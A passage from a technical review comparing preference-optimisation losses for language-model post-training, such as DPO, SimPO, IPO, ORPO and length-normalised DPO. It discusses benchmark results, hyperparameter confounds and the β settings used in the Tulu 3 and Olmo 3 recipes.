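| IPO | 64.2 ± 0.7% | 59.7 ± 0.6% | 70.3 ± 1.4% |
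| ORPO | 52.6 ± 1.7% | 51.2 ± 7.5% | 49.5 ± 6.2% |
| SFT | 63.1% | 59.8% | 70.3% |

The paper's own methods are TPO-S, which is SimPO with label smoothing, and TPO-H. TPO-H's gradient has a constant size when the gap is far below the target and shrinks as the gap approaches it. This makes TPO-H the method most similar to a hinge loss in this comparison, although it uses no reference model and lowers the gap when it exceeds the target. TPO-H matched SimPO on two models and beat it by about 2 points on the third.

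The main weakness of Xu and colleagues' comparison is that they ran the existing methods at their published default settings. ORPO finished 9 to 21 points below the SFT model in their tests, but it tied with the best methods once Gorbatovski and colleagues had tuned it and separated its supervised stage. The two studies used different models and tests, but the settings probably explain much of a gap this large.

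IPO's low ranking may have a similar cause. Xu and colleagues set its target margin at 5, and on two of the three models it scored about the same as the SFT model. The best IPO run on Llama 3.1 8B used a target 100 times as large. A target of 5 may have kept the policy from changing enough, in which case the result is weak evidence about the squared loss itself.

TPO-S had the highest average on all three models, but its lead over SimPO was only 0.3 points on DeepSeek-R1 and 0.5 on Qwen3.5. The 2.6-point lead on Ministral is more convincing (p = 0.013). Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that TPO-S is competitive.

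It is less clear that label smoothing produced the lead. TPO-S subtracts 0.5 from the per-token gap and multiplies the result by β = 0.1. For any gap between 0 and 1, the logistic weight therefore stays close to one half, and smoothing with ε = 0.05 reduces it by about a tenth. This reduction is nearly the same for every pair, so Adam largely cancels it. The lead could instead come from the choice of β, since SimPO ran at its own defaults.

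Preference accuracy, the share of pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, would have been a misleading measure of these differences. On UltraFeedback, SimPO's preference accuracy for Qwen3.5 was 7.6 points higher than DPO's, but its IFEval score was only 0.3 points higher.

Rankings also change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used a single codebase for about 240 training runs on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each. The algorithms' ranking was unstable and reversed between some model sizes. Results from one 8-billion-parameter model are therefore a poor basis for choosing a loss for a much larger model.

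### What open models report using

Few developers publish enough detail to show which loss they used. The Allen Institute for AI does, and its reports describe a logistic loss with a reference model and length normalisation:

−log σ(β[log-ratio of y_w / |y_w| − log-ratio of y_l / |y_l|])

In the earlier example where training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02, both averages are 0.02 and their difference is zero, so the policy gets no credit for length alone.

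*Tulu 3* (2024) compared standard DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only length-normalised DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall, and the final recipe used it with β = 5. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the same loss and β for its 7- and 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and its 7-billion-parameter chat model, each trained on 150,000 to 260,000 preference pairs.

*Olmo 3* varied only the learning rate and the number of pairs. Performance improved with training up to a point that depended on the task, then declined. Earlier experiments found that performance also rose and then fell as policies moved away from their reference models.

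*Tulu 3* tried three losses, all of them logistic, and *Olmo 3* kept the loss fixed, so these recipes are not evidence against the hinge loss.

Other researchers have adopted the recipe. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to retrain OLMo 2 7B, again with β = 5. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies length normalisation to models from several developers, with β = 5 for all but the smallest model, which uses β = 0.5. The original DPO loss sums over tokens, and the experiments needed a separate setting to turn normalisation on, although the paper describes DPO as inherently length-normalised.

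The β of 5 in *Olmo 3* applies to length-normalised log-ratios, so it is not directly comparable with the usual 0.1, which applies to summed log-ratios. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* multiplies the β for summed log-ratios by a typical response length to get the length-normalised equivalent. In one dataset that length was 364.5 tokens, so a β of 0.05 became 18.2. By the same rule, a length-normalised β of 5 corresponds to about 0.014 for summed log-ratios in that dataset, and to 0.001 for reasoning responses of 5,000 tokens. The conversion is exact only when both responses have the typical length, but it places the *Olmo 3* setting well below the common default and close to the small values that worked best for DPO on UltraFeedback.

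An even smaller β might work better. *GroupDPO* (2026) trains the 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* SFT model with a supervised term and a related loss that compares a group of eight responses per prompt. At the end of training, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.5% with β = 2, 48.7% with β = 5 and 38.5% with β = 15. Without the supervised term, the average at β = 2 fell from 42.9% after 300 steps to 2.1% after 1,139.
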